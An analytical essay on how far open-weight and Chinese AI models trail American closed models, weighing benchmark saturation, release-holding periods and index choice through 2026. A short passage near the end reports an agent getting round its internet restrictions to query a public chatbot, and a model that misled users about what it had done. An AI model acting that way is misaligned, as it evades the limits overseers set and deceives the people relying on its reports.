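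The leading American model scored 1,405 in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026, a gain of about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the open–closed gap of 49 points is a lag of roughly six or seven months, and the US–China gap of 39 points is a lag of about five.

### Benchmarks that ran out of room

The AI Index also reported gaps on four ordinary benchmarks, and some of these fell even faster. Stanford HAI gives the American lead over China, in percentage points, at the end of each year:

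| Benchmark | What it tests | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| MMMU | Expert-level questions with images | 13.5 | 8.1 |

The lead of closed models over open ones on MMLU fell from 15.9 points to 0.1.

Part of this narrowing happens automatically when a test becomes too easy. Suppose two models are ten ECI points apart and a benchmark has a slope of 0.1. If the benchmark's difficulty is halfway between the models, the formula behind the ECI gives expected scores of 38% and 62%, a gap of 24 percentage points. If the models are 25 and 35 ECI points above the difficulty, the expected scores are 92% and 97%. The gap is then less than five percentage points, although the stronger model is still ten ECI points ahead.

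The results on MMMU, the benchmark with the most room left for improvement, fit this explanation. The best model of 2024 scored 78.2%, below the human level of 82.6%, and the American lead fell by less than half. On MATH, where the best models were already above the human level, the lead fell by more than nine-tenths. Chinese developers may also have been weaker at handling images, so saturation may not fully explain the difference. But a gap of 0.3 points on MMLU is poor evidence that the two countries' best models were equally capable.

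Saturation would shrink the score gap regardless of holding periods, even if every lab released its models the day it finished them.

### Epoch AI's average lags

The ECI was designed to avoid this problem, and Epoch AI used it in October 2025 to estimate how far open models had trailed closed ones since 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months (rounded to three in the headline), with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The average score gap was seven points, with an interval of 0 to 14. At times the gap closed completely. For example, Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

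Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months for Chinese models, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States.

The gap averaged seven months for Chinese models but 3.5 months for open models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight. One reason is that the best open models before 2025 often came from Meta or the French company Mistral. The LessWrong study of 17 benchmarks found that restricting the open models to Chinese ones barely changed the gap after July 2024 but made the earlier gap notably larger.

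The rest is probably due to method. In the US–China comparison, Epoch counted two scores as tied only if they were within one point. In the open–closed comparison, any difference that wasn't statistically significant counted as a tie, which helps followers most when scores are uncertain. The 90% interval is almost 12 points wide for GPT-4's score but only about four for o3's. The significance rule therefore probably shortened the early lags more than the late ones, and hid some of the narrowing.

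Neither average shows a trend by itself. Testing for a false collapse requires an early lag, a late lag, and the holding periods of the models involved.

### From GPT-4 to o1-preview

The best-documented fall in the lag comes from comparing two pairs of models. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, widely seen as the first open model at GPT-4's level, 16.3 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months after OpenAI released o1-preview, so the measured lag was 12 months shorter.

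OpenAI held GPT-4 for about 7.2 months after pretraining. The true lead at GPT-4's level was therefore 23.5 months, minus however long Meta held Llama 3.1. At o1-preview's level it was 4.3 months plus OpenAI's holding period, minus DeepSeek's. If Meta and DeepSeek waited equally long, their holding periods cancel out:

fall in true lead = 23.5 − (4.3 + o1-preview's holding period) = 19.2 − o1-preview's holding period

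If OpenAI held o1-preview for less than 7.2 months, the true lead fell by more than the measured 12 months. For the lead not to have fallen at all, OpenAI would have to have held o1-preview for at least 19.2 months. It would then have had a model that good by early February 2023, before it released GPT-4.

If OpenAI held o1-preview for ten months, the upper limit, the true lead fell by 9.2 months, and the longer holding period accounts for the other 2.8 months of the measured fall. If OpenAI reached o1-preview's level in the summer of 2024 and held the model for two months, the true lead fell by 17.2 months.

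Meta and DeepSeek may not have waited equally long. Meta held Llama 3.1 405B for at most 3.2 months, and DeepSeek held R1 for at most about 1.4. The table gives the fall in the true lead, in months, for the extreme combinations:

| OpenAI held o1-preview for | Meta and DeepSeek waited equally long | Meta waited 3.2 months, DeepSeek didn't wait | Meta didn't wait, DeepSeek waited 1.4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
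| 2 months | 17.2 | 14.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.2 months | 12.0 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 months | 9.2 | 6.0 | 10.6 |
| 19.2 months | 0 | −3.2 | 1.4 |

The smallest realistic estimate of the fall is six months, in the third row. Using the shortest possible holding period for GPT-4, 6.4 months, reduces that estimate to 5.2 months. Changes in holding periods could therefore explain a little over half of the measured fall if every uncertain date turned out the same way, but not all of it.

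If GPT-4 counts as complete only after its final tuning, OpenAI held it for a few days, and the true lead fell by about 12 months minus o1-preview's holding period. But then o1-preview's holding period should also start at the end of its tuning. That would rule out the ten-month limit, which counts from an early prototype. If OpenAI held each model for a few weeks, the true fall is close to the measured one.

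### The same test for Chinese models

Chinese developers reached GPT-4's level slightly before Meta did. DeepSeek-V2 was released on 7 May 2024, 13.8 months after GPT-4. It scores 125.5 in Epoch AI's table, which counts as a tie with GPT-4's 125.8. R1 is again the match for o1-preview, so the measured US–China lag fell by 9.5 months, to 4.3 months.

The measured lead fell by 9.5 months. Adding GPT-4's holding period of 7.2 months gives 16.7 months, and subtracting o1-preview's holding period then gives the fall in the true lead, assuming DeepSeek held V2 and R1 for equally long. If OpenAI held o1-preview for ten months, the true lead fell by 6.7 months.

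DeepSeek's holding period for V2 is unknown, so this comparison assumes it was the same as R1's. The remaining 6.7 months would disappear only if DeepSeek had held V2 for 6.7 months longer than R1, which means finishing it by mid-October 2023. But DeepSeek released an older model, DeepSeek LLM 67B, at the end of November 2023. It would be strange for a company trying to build a reputation to release that model while holding back V2.

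A difference of a few ECI points could change this pair considerably. The 90% interval for DeepSeek-V2 runs from 118 to 128, so it could have been well short of GPT-4. If it was, a later model closed the gap, the lag at GPT-4's level was longer than 13.8 months, and the fall was larger.

### Did R1 really match o1-preview?

The more serious doubt is about the 4.3-month figure. On Epoch AI's index, R1 scores four points higher than o1-preview, though the margins of error overlap. On other tests, the match came later or had not yet happened when the results were published.

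Cloutier and colleagues give a closing time of 8.5 months for o1-preview, about twice as long. That puts the match in late May 2025, when DeepSeek released an updated R1. The measured lead then falls by 7.8 months from GPT-4 to o1-preview. The true lead falls by 15 months minus o1-preview's holding period, again assuming equal waits for the followers. If OpenAI held o1-preview for ten months, the true lead fell by five months. If Meta also held Llama 3.1 for the full 3.2 months and DeepSeek released the updated R1 immediately, the true lead fell by less than two months.

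There was hardly any collapse on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with Llama 3.1 405B. R1 arrived four months after o1-preview but didn't catch up with the closed reasoning models, and neither did the updated version in May. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open model had reached o1-preview's level on these tasks. The lag had gone from over a year to at least 11 months, and it was still growing.

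This evidence comes from one benchmark with 19 tasks, and the published conclusions are explicitly tentative. On this benchmark, the size of the collapse depends more on what counts as matching o1-preview than on when OpenAI finished the model. Moving the match from January to May 2025 reduces the measured fall in the gap by 4.2 months, while assuming the longest plausible delay between finishing and releasing o1-preview reduces the true fall by 2.8 months.

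The two leads being compared are also unusual. GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in 2023, so open developers had an exceptionally large gap to close. o1-preview was the first model of its kind, released when, according to Amodei, small sums still bought huge gains. R1 could therefore catch up quickly even if open developers had not become faster in general.

### Why the lag series disagree

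The LessWrong study and Yaroslav Bulatov's series, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, both track open models over several years but seem to show opposite trends. In the LessWrong study, the gap is smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. By 2026, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions aren't published, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Bulatov's series uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and its gap peaks at 9.8 months in December 2024, then falls to between 2 and 3.5 months.

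Holding periods can't explain much of the difference between the two series, because both use largely the same release dates. If closed labs started releasing sooner, the lag in both series would rise. Holding periods can push the series apart only when the two series match the same open model with different closed models that were held for different lengths of time, and then by at most the difference between those holding periods.

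DeepSeek-V3, the model at Bulatov's peak, shows how much depends on the scale. DeepSeek released it on 26 December 2024, and four sets of scores match it with four different dates:

| Scores used | Closed model matched | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, in Bulatov's series | Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 9.8 months |
| Composite by Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 7.5 months |
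| ECI, Epoch AI's October 2025 table | o1-preview and o1-mini (September 2024) | 3.4 months |
| ECI, Epoch AI's US–China table | o1 (December 2024) | 0.3 months |

The last two rows apply Bulatov's rule to Epoch's figures, using the earliest closed model with at least the same score. They differ because the October table scores the original V3 at 132.3 and the March 2025 version at 136.2, while the US–China table gives both versions 136.5. The US–China table therefore credits the original V3, from December, with an improvement DeepSeek made three months later, which reduces its lag to nine days.

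So the choice of index can change a single model's lag by nine months. That is longer than any holding period consistent with the evidence for the models in these comparisons, except possibly o1-preview's ten months.

#### Old models on a new index

Bulatov applies the current version of the Artificial Analysis index to models of every age. This avoids switching tests partway through, but the index consists of hard recent benchmarks on which old models score very low. *How far behind is open-source AI?* warns that this makes the order of the 2023 models noisy. Solar Mini, a small model, had to be removed from the series manually because the index ranked it above Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, which were clearly stronger at the time.

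When scores bunch near the bottom, a difference of a point or two can move the match to a closed model released many months earlier or later. This may also affect models from 2024, though less severely, so the peak at DeepSeek-V3 is weaker evidence than the low values since. Bulatov's series also has just 23 entries, one for each open model that set a new record, so a single bad match is easy to see on the chart.

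The LessWrong study has the opposite weakness. For the early years, it relies partly on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Many of those scores come from the developers themselves, who didn't all run the tests the same way.

The peak and the low point may also both be real. DeepSeek-V3 answers directly, while R1, released less than four weeks later, reasons at length before answering. That reasoning greatly improves scores on hard science and mathematics questions. An index made mostly of such questions could show open models far behind in December and close to the frontier in January.

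#### Averages of raw scores

*How far do open weights trail the frontier* responds to a chart based on the Artificial Analysis index by recalculating the lag with the ECI. The two curves differ noticeably, and the post suggests that the late collapse in the original chart may appear because the chart doesn't model scores with a logistic curve. A simple average treats a rise from 50% to 60% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 85% to 95%, although the second usually requires a much larger gain in capability. When closed models approach the top of several tests, their lead in average score shrinks, as it did on MMLU.

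This can shorten the lag as well as the score gap. If the leader's new models barely raise the average, a slightly better open model can pass several of them at once. A reader of the post objected that Epoch's own estimates agreed closely with the Artificial Analysis chart, so the effect may not be large.

#### Which lags get counted

The two series also measure the lag differently when an open model makes a big jump. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a test and a new one scores 60%. Four closed models had already reached 45% twelve months earlier, 50% nine months earlier, 55% six months earlier and 60% three months earlier. Bulatov's method uses the first closed model that matched the new one and records a lag of three months. The LessWrong method records a lag for each of the four closed models, and these lags average 7.5 months.

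Both answers are valid. The shorter figure is the lag on the day the new model came out, when the open frontier had just advanced. The longer one also reflects how long users of open models had gone without each level of capability. This alone could explain much of the difference between Bulatov's 2 to 3.5 months and the 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks.

#### Public and private tests

The gap in 2026 is roughly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. The most likely reason is that open developers optimise more for public tests, or filter the test questions less carefully out of their training data. Training on the test questions, known as contamination, inflates a model's score. The named benchmarks in the Artificial Analysis index include GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and a terminal-use test. The LessWrong study counts all three as public, so Bulatov's low figures should be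 compared with the shorter of the study's two ranges.

Private tests also have faults, some of which make the gap look longer than it is. Testers often run open Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developers, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised the scores of closed models.

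The measured lag depends on the subject tested, even within one organisation's work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months on the general index for early 2026, but about seven months on reading IKEA assembly instructions and six to seven months on hacking.

Contamination, like a holding period, distorts a trend only if it changes. It could make the gap falsely appear to narrow only if the unfair boost it gives open models grew over time. The LessWrong study finds almost the same trend on public and private tests, so growing contamination probably didn't produce the narrowing before 2025 or hide a different trend afterwards.

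Stanford HAI cites research arguing that developers can also climb the Arena rankings without a better model by testing several variants privately and publishing only the best. Critics accused Meta of using specially tuned variants for Llama 4, and Meta disputed the claims. Open and closed developers could both use these methods, so the effect on the gap is unclear.

### The best case for a false collapse

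Holding periods could have misled people most about the score gaps. Stanford HAI reports two low points in these gaps, and both came when OpenAI had a much better model it hadn't released. In August 2024, o1-preview was weeks from release. In February 2025, OpenAI had already announced o3 but didn't release it until April.

Epoch AI's scores give an idea of how much this matters. In January 2024, GPT-4 was 7.8 points ahead of Mixtral 8x7B, the best open model with a score. In August, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 2.2 points ahead of Llama 3.1 405B. But o1-preview, released on 12 September, scores 135.3, 7.5 points above Llama. OpenAI had almost certainly finished it by August, and if so, the leader's internal lead that month was nearly as large in points as GPT-4's public lead had been in January.

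A fair comparison should also include models that were unreleased in January, but little is known about them. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus that March with a score of 126.6. If it was ready in January, the lead then was 8.6 points, and the gap fell by about one point rather than more than five. Each model's score has a margin of error of several points, so a one-point drop can't be distinguished from no change.

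So the near-tie of August 2024 was mostly an accident of timing and doesn't show that open developers had nearly caught up with what closed labs could build. The near-tie of February 2025 is weak evidence of catching up for the same reason, since R1 was much further behind the unreleased o3 than behind the released o1.

This argument is much weaker against the fall in the lag. A model awaiting release in August 2024 affects only the later lag, through o1-preview's holding period, and not the 16.3 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The table above already includes ten months for that holding period. If R1 matched o1-preview, the lag fell by at least five months in the worst case, and by more than 12 if OpenAI held o1-preview for less time than GPT-4 and both followers held their models for the same length of time.

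The real fall could also be smaller if followers learn from released models. DeepSeek saw o1-preview in September 2024 and may have learned from it that reasoning models were worth building. If OpenAI had waited until the following spring to release it, R1 might have come later too. In that case, the 4.3-month gap would measure how fast a follower can copy a released model, and a longer holding period would have preserved some of OpenAI's lead.

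### Was the reopening real?

Shorter holding periods at closed labs would more naturally explain the gap's widening after early 2025 than its collapse before then. On Epoch AI's index, no Chinese model had matched o3 by mid-December 2025, eight months after o3's release. That gap is at least 3.7 months longer than the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1.

A shorter holding period could explain the whole increase in the measured lag so far only if OpenAI held o3 for at least 3.7 months less than o1-preview, assuming Chinese developers' waits stayed the same. This is possible at the upper limit, where OpenAI held o1-preview for ten months and o3 for four, a drop of six months. If it held o1-preview for only two months and o3 for four, the true lead grew by more than the measured lag did.

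The eight-month figure also depends on a small difference in scores. Epoch counts models within one point of each other as tied, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored 1.5 points below o3 in July 2025. If it had scored half a point higher, the lag would have been 3.3 months and the gap for this pair would not have reopened.

The LessWrong trend is more reliable because it combines about 110 lags. If its low point was around four months, like the lag between o1-preview and R1, the gap on private tests had grown by four to six months by 2026. Shorter holding periods could explain all of that growth only if closed labs held the models that R1 and its contemporaries matched for four to six months longer than they held the models of 2025. If they held the later models for one to four months, they would have had to hold the earlier ones for at least five. OpenAI might have held o1-preview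 that long, but Anthropic probably held Claude 3.5 Sonnet for about two months, so most of the widening on private tests is probably real.

On public tests, the increase from the same starting point was at most about two months. A fall of that size in closed labs' holding periods would be enough to produce it.

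## Longer holding periods in 2026 and the apparent catch-up of Chinese open models

The gap between open and closed models probably widened during 2025, but it seemed to close again in July 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat most American models on several popular tests. By then, leading American labs were keeping some of their best models from the public for months, partly because of how well those models could hack. When a leader holds its models for longer, followers look closer than they are, so this time the error could make them appear to catch up when they hadn't. Whether it was large enough to do so depends on how much longer the labs waited and which American models Kimi K3 had caught up with.

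### How long American labs waited

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. According to scaling01, who cites the model's system card, Anthropic's staff had access to it from 24 February. Anthropic gave it to a limited group on 7 April. The general public first got a model of about the same ability when Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days (3.5 months) after internal use began. The February version may have been weaker than the April one, in which case the holding period was shorter, but still at least the 63 days from 7 April to 9 June.

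Fable 5 was at first available for only three days. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the US government restricted the model to citizens and that Anthropic suspended access to it. The suspension lasted from 12 June to 1 July. The release date is still 9 June, because the general public could use the model that day. Counting from 1 July would lengthen the holding period to 4.2 months.

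A long holding period at one lab doesn't always delay the public frontier by the same amount. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, and Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 161.7, compared with 162.5 for Fable 5. If the two models are about equally good, the public got this level of capability 58 days after Anthropic's staff did.

For OpenAI's models, the available dates give only lower limits on holding periods. GPT-5.6 Sol had a limited release before its general release on 9 July. METR published a test of it in June, so OpenAI held it for at least nine days before the general release. On 7 August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI couldn't rule out dangerous hacking abilities in its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations 27 days later, on 3 September, and said ChatGPT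 subscribers would get it over the following days.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI called off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done or carried on with a task without checking, even when that could be risky. But OpenAI still had a model with 6.1's abilities, and it hoped to build later models on the same base.

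OpenAI almost certainly launched the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on or after 9 November, because *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares it with Claude Fable 5.2, which came out that day. News of the cancelled launch had come out by 28 September. If 6.2 is at least as capable as 6.1, OpenAI held back 6.1's level of capability for at least six weeks.

| Model | Earliest evidence of completion | General release | Holding period |
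|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff access on 24 February | 9 June, as Fable 5 | About 3.5 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's test in June | 9 July | At least 9 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's warning on 7 August | Early September | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Launch cancelled by 28 September | 9 November or later, as GPT-6.2 Astra | At least 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Partners had a preview "for some time", according to Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* | 9 November | Unknown |

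It isn't clear that these waits were longer than before. In late 2025, the leading closed labs held their models for somewhere between one and four months, and Fable 5's wait of 3.5 months is within that range. Judging by Fable 5, holding periods grew by at most two and a half months, and perhaps not at all.

### Models that are only partly public

A single model can be public for some purposes and restricted for others. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has vetted. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but it blocks high-risk requests about hacking and biology, which an older Opus model answers instead.

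The release date therefore depends on the capability. It is 9 November for mathematics or ordinary programming, but for high-risk hacking the public still has only what the older model will do. A general index and an index of hacking ability may need different release dates for the same model.

Government reviews can also increase the difference in holding periods between closed and open models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for hacking risk. The framework reportedly doesn't cover open models yet. If a review delays only closed models by a month, the measured lag of open models shrinks by a month.

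### Delayed releases and training pauses

A lab that delays a release still has the model. A lab that pauses training gets its next model later, so a follower that keeps working can really gain on it. In this invented example, the leader would normally finish and release a model on 1 July, and the follower matches it on 1 March the next year:

| | Leader completes | Leader releases | Measured lag | True lead |
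|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 1 July | 1 July | 8 months | 8 months |
| Three-month release delay | 1 July | 1 October | 5 months | 8 months |
| Three-month training pause | 1 October | 1 October | 5 months | 5 months |

An outsider who sees only release dates can't tell the delay from the pause.

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026. Around the same time, it halted training on its most powerful models because an agent had found a loophole in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI considers the two cases separate. The cancelled launch reduces the measured lag and leaves the true lead almost unchanged, although fixing the model's behaviour may take staff and chips away from its successor.

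The halt in training could shorten the true lead, but by no more than the length of the halt. The loss is probably smaller, because researchers can still prepare data, plan experiments and work on less powerful models. The halt came more than two months after Kimi K3 was released, so it can't explain why Kimi K3 looked so close to the frontier.

### Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026

The best estimate from before Kimi K3 is Epoch AI's average lag of four months, or six if statistical ties don't count. The average score gap over the same period, from January to late May 2026, was eight points, with a 90% interval of seven to 11. Epoch says the real gap may be larger, because some closed models are unreleased and open models do worse on private tests.

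Mythos Preview gives an idea of how much the unreleased models affect the score gap. It has no official ECI, but scaling01 estimates its score at 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. That estimate is 4.4 points above the best public model's score for the nine days from 24 February, 3.3 points above for the next seven weeks and 1.7 points above for the rest of Epoch's period. Including Mythos Preview from 24 February would raise the average gap by about 1.7 points, to just under ten. The gap would be larger if another lab had a better unreleased model.

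Including Mythos Preview wouldn't change the measured four-month lag, because the best open model of the period, Kimi K2.6, scored only 151.6. The true lead depends on how long closed labs held the models that open developers were matching, most of which came out in late 2025. If closed labs held them for one to four months before release, the true lead was five to eight months, minus the open developers' own holding periods.

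### How far behind was Kimi K3?

Kimi K3's strong results restarted the debate. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives it 57 points on the company's Intelligence Index, comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It did even better on AA-Briefcase, a private test of office work, where its rating of 1,543 was second only to Fable 5's 1,574. By the Elo formula used in chess, Fable 5 should win only about 54% of comparisons between the two.

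scaling01 measured Kimi K3's lag by finding the American models that scored just below and just above it:

| Index | Model just below | Model just above | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Opus 4.8 (28 May) | Fable 5 (9 June) | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Preliminary ECI | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) | GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

Most of the difference comes from what the indexes test. scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's 35 benchmarks have a similar tilt, with 24 testing agents or vision and none testing hacking or long documents. Kimi K3 was much weaker at advanced mathematics, scoring below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath.

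scaling01 had to work with a preliminary ECI of 155.5, calculated from the few results available. In its data from 1 September, Epoch AI gives Kimi K3 157.3, with a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. This is still between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months doesn't change. Drawing a straight line between the two models gives a lag of 4.9 months, down from scaling01's central estimate of 5.3.

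The lag would be shorter if statistical ties counted as catching up, as they do in Epoch's method. Kimi K3 is 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, well within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 Pro led the public frontier until 23 April, so a literal reading of Epoch's rule could give a lag of 2.8 months.

Kimi K3 doesn't look like a break in the Chinese trend. thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary ECI was exactly on that trend. Other Chinese developers came close to it within a month. Epoch gives 154.4 to DeepSeek's V4 Flash (31 July), 156.4 to Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max (2 August) and 155.2 to DeepSeek's V4 Pro (13 August). None passed Kimi K3, but all three scored higher than the best Chinese model before it, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6.

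### Did held-back models create the catch-up?

scaling01 thinks that they mostly did. In his view, Kimi K3 seemed to catch up because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models, given the uncertain legal situation around hacking and weapons risks. He adds that nobody would have talked about a catch-up if the two companies had already released GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, which he presumed had finished training.

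That explanation fits the score gap well. The day before Kimi K3 came out, GLM-5.2 had the highest ECI score of any open model, 152.0, and trailed Fable 5 by 10.5 points. Kimi K3 cut the gap to 5.2 points. In September, Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167, which put Kimi K3 almost ten points behind. If OpenAI had released Astra before 16 July, the score gap would have been nearly as large after Kimi K3 as before.

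Unusually long holding periods may not have caused the near-tie. The public frontier's score jumps when a new frontier model comes out, so the gap tends to shrink between releases. Epoch's trend line for the public frontier was at 163.4 on 16 July, less than a point above Fable 5's score. The trend rises 14 points a year, so the public frontier was less than a month behind its usual pace. If the labs were holding models for much longer than before, their internal progress must have sped up enough to offset the delay.

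Held-back models explain much less of the lag on the ECI, which starts from models that OpenAI released in February and March.

The lag on the Artificial Analysis index is measured from Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview three months before Opus 4.8 came out. If the February version of Mythos Preview was already better than Kimi K3, American developers had reached Kimi K3's level by 24 February, 4.7 months before Moonshot released it. In that case, the true lead was at least 4.7 months minus the time Moonshot held Kimi K3 before release. The 4.7-month figure is about three months longer than the lag measured on the Artificial Analysis index, but almost the same as the lag measured on the ECI.

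The choice of index matters less when American models are dated by completion instead of release. With release dates, the two indexes' estimates for Kimi K3 differ by more than three months. Most of that difference disappears if Mythos Preview was as good in February as Fable 5 was in June, although scaling01 cautions that the February version may not have been the one in the system card.

#### Learning from Fable 5

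Some of the catch-up may have come from learning from American models. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, is clearly part of the explanation for Kimi K3, but nowhere near all of it. However, Moonshot had little time to learn from Fable 5, which was available for only three days in June and 15 in July before Kimi K3 came out. If Moonshot did depend on Fable 5, Anthropic's long wait before releasing it in June also delayed Kimi K3 and protected some of the American lead.

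#### When will Chinese models match Mythos Preview?

scaling01's forecast date of 7 March 2027 implies a lag of 12.4 months from internal use, 11.0 from the limited release or 8.9 from Fable 5's general release. The date is itself uncertain, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Zhipu arrive earlier, on 23 and 31 December. If Moonshot matches Mythos Preview on 23 December, the lag will be 9.9 months from internal use but only 6.5 from general release.

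Epoch's later scores don't clearly bring the date forward. Kimi K3 gained 1.8 points over its preliminary score, but Fable 5 rose from 160 to 162.5, so the gap between them grew slightly.

### The gap in hacking

American labs restrict their models most in hacking, so holding periods should eventually distort the gap most there. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and as Opus 4.5 on longer exercises. Anthropic released those two models in February 2026 and November 2025, so AISI put the lag at four to seven months.

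On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged by six to seven months in hacking, using a special version of the ECI on which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. This estimate and the July one use different tests and different open models, so they don't show that the gap grew between those months. Holding periods also explain little of the difference between Epoch's estimates of four months for general capability and six to seven for hacking, unless closed labs held models longer when those models were good at hacking.

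Neither hacking estimate includes the Mythos Preview delay yet. GLM-5.3 was out by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it, so a lag of six to seven months goes back to February at the latest, before Mythos Preview was available to anyone outside Anthropic.

When an open model matches Mythos Preview, which AISI says produced one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, the measured lag will depend on the starting date. The lag will be six weeks shorter if counted from the limited release than from internal use. It may be impossible to count from general release if the public version blocks the tasks used to compare the models.

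### Does the catch-up time halve with each generation?

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim about convergence. They found that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved with each of their three eras.

Cloutier and colleagues' first closing time, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.1 405B, was about 17 months, counting from 1 March 2023, when OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. The second was 8.5 months and the third was 4.8, which fits the claim well. But the third depends on which model starts the era. GPT-5.2 scored higher on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but they chose Claude Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the first reliable agent. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, so if the era starts with that model, the closing time fell by less than a third from the second era to the third.

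The pattern disappears on the ECI. The last column below uses Epoch AI's scores and counts to the first open model with at least the same score:

| Closed model | Closing time found by Cloutier and colleagues | Closing time on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 17 months (Llama 3.1 405B) | 4.6 months (Llama 2 70B) |
| o1-preview | 8.5 months (updated R1) | 4.3 months (R1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months (Kimi K2.6) | 4.4 months (GLM-5.1) |
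| GPT-5.2 | 6 months (GLM-5.2) | 7.1 months (Kimi K3) |

The first row is the least certain. Epoch scores the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 113.0 and Llama 2 70B at 113.6, but the margins of error are wide, and on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, Llama 2 scored barely half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Using the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo makes little difference, since an open model passed its score of 118.2 just over five months later. So the halving depends heavily on the choice of tests, even before accounting for holding periods.

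Cloutier and colleagues respond to the objection that longer safety testing has shortened recent closing times by comparing GPT-4's holding period of 218 days with an assumed 114 days for Fable 5. They are right that holding periods fell between the first era and the third, but this doesn't answer the objection for the second and third. Suppose labs held models for seven months in 2022, one month in 2024 and four months in 2026. Holding periods would then have grown by three months between the second era and the third. That would make the closing time fall by three months even if the true lead stayed the same.

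Evidence about the models whose closing times Cloutier and colleagues measured supports them better than their own reply does. For holding periods to explain the whole fall from 8.5 months to 4.8, Anthropic must have held Opus 4.5 for 3.7 months longer than OpenAI held o1-preview, assuming that the open developers waited equally long. Opus 4.5's data cutoff limits its holding period to 3.8 months, so OpenAI would have had to release o1-preview within days of finishing it. If GPT-5.2 is the starting point instead, OpenAI would have had to hold o1-preview for less than a month. That is possible but unlikely, because OpenAI's work on reasoning models went back to 2023.

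The objection is much stronger for Kimi K3, which scores higher than Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues use, although they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. Moonshot took 37 days (1.2 months) to match Fable 5 counting from Fable's release, or 4.7 months counting from the day Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview.
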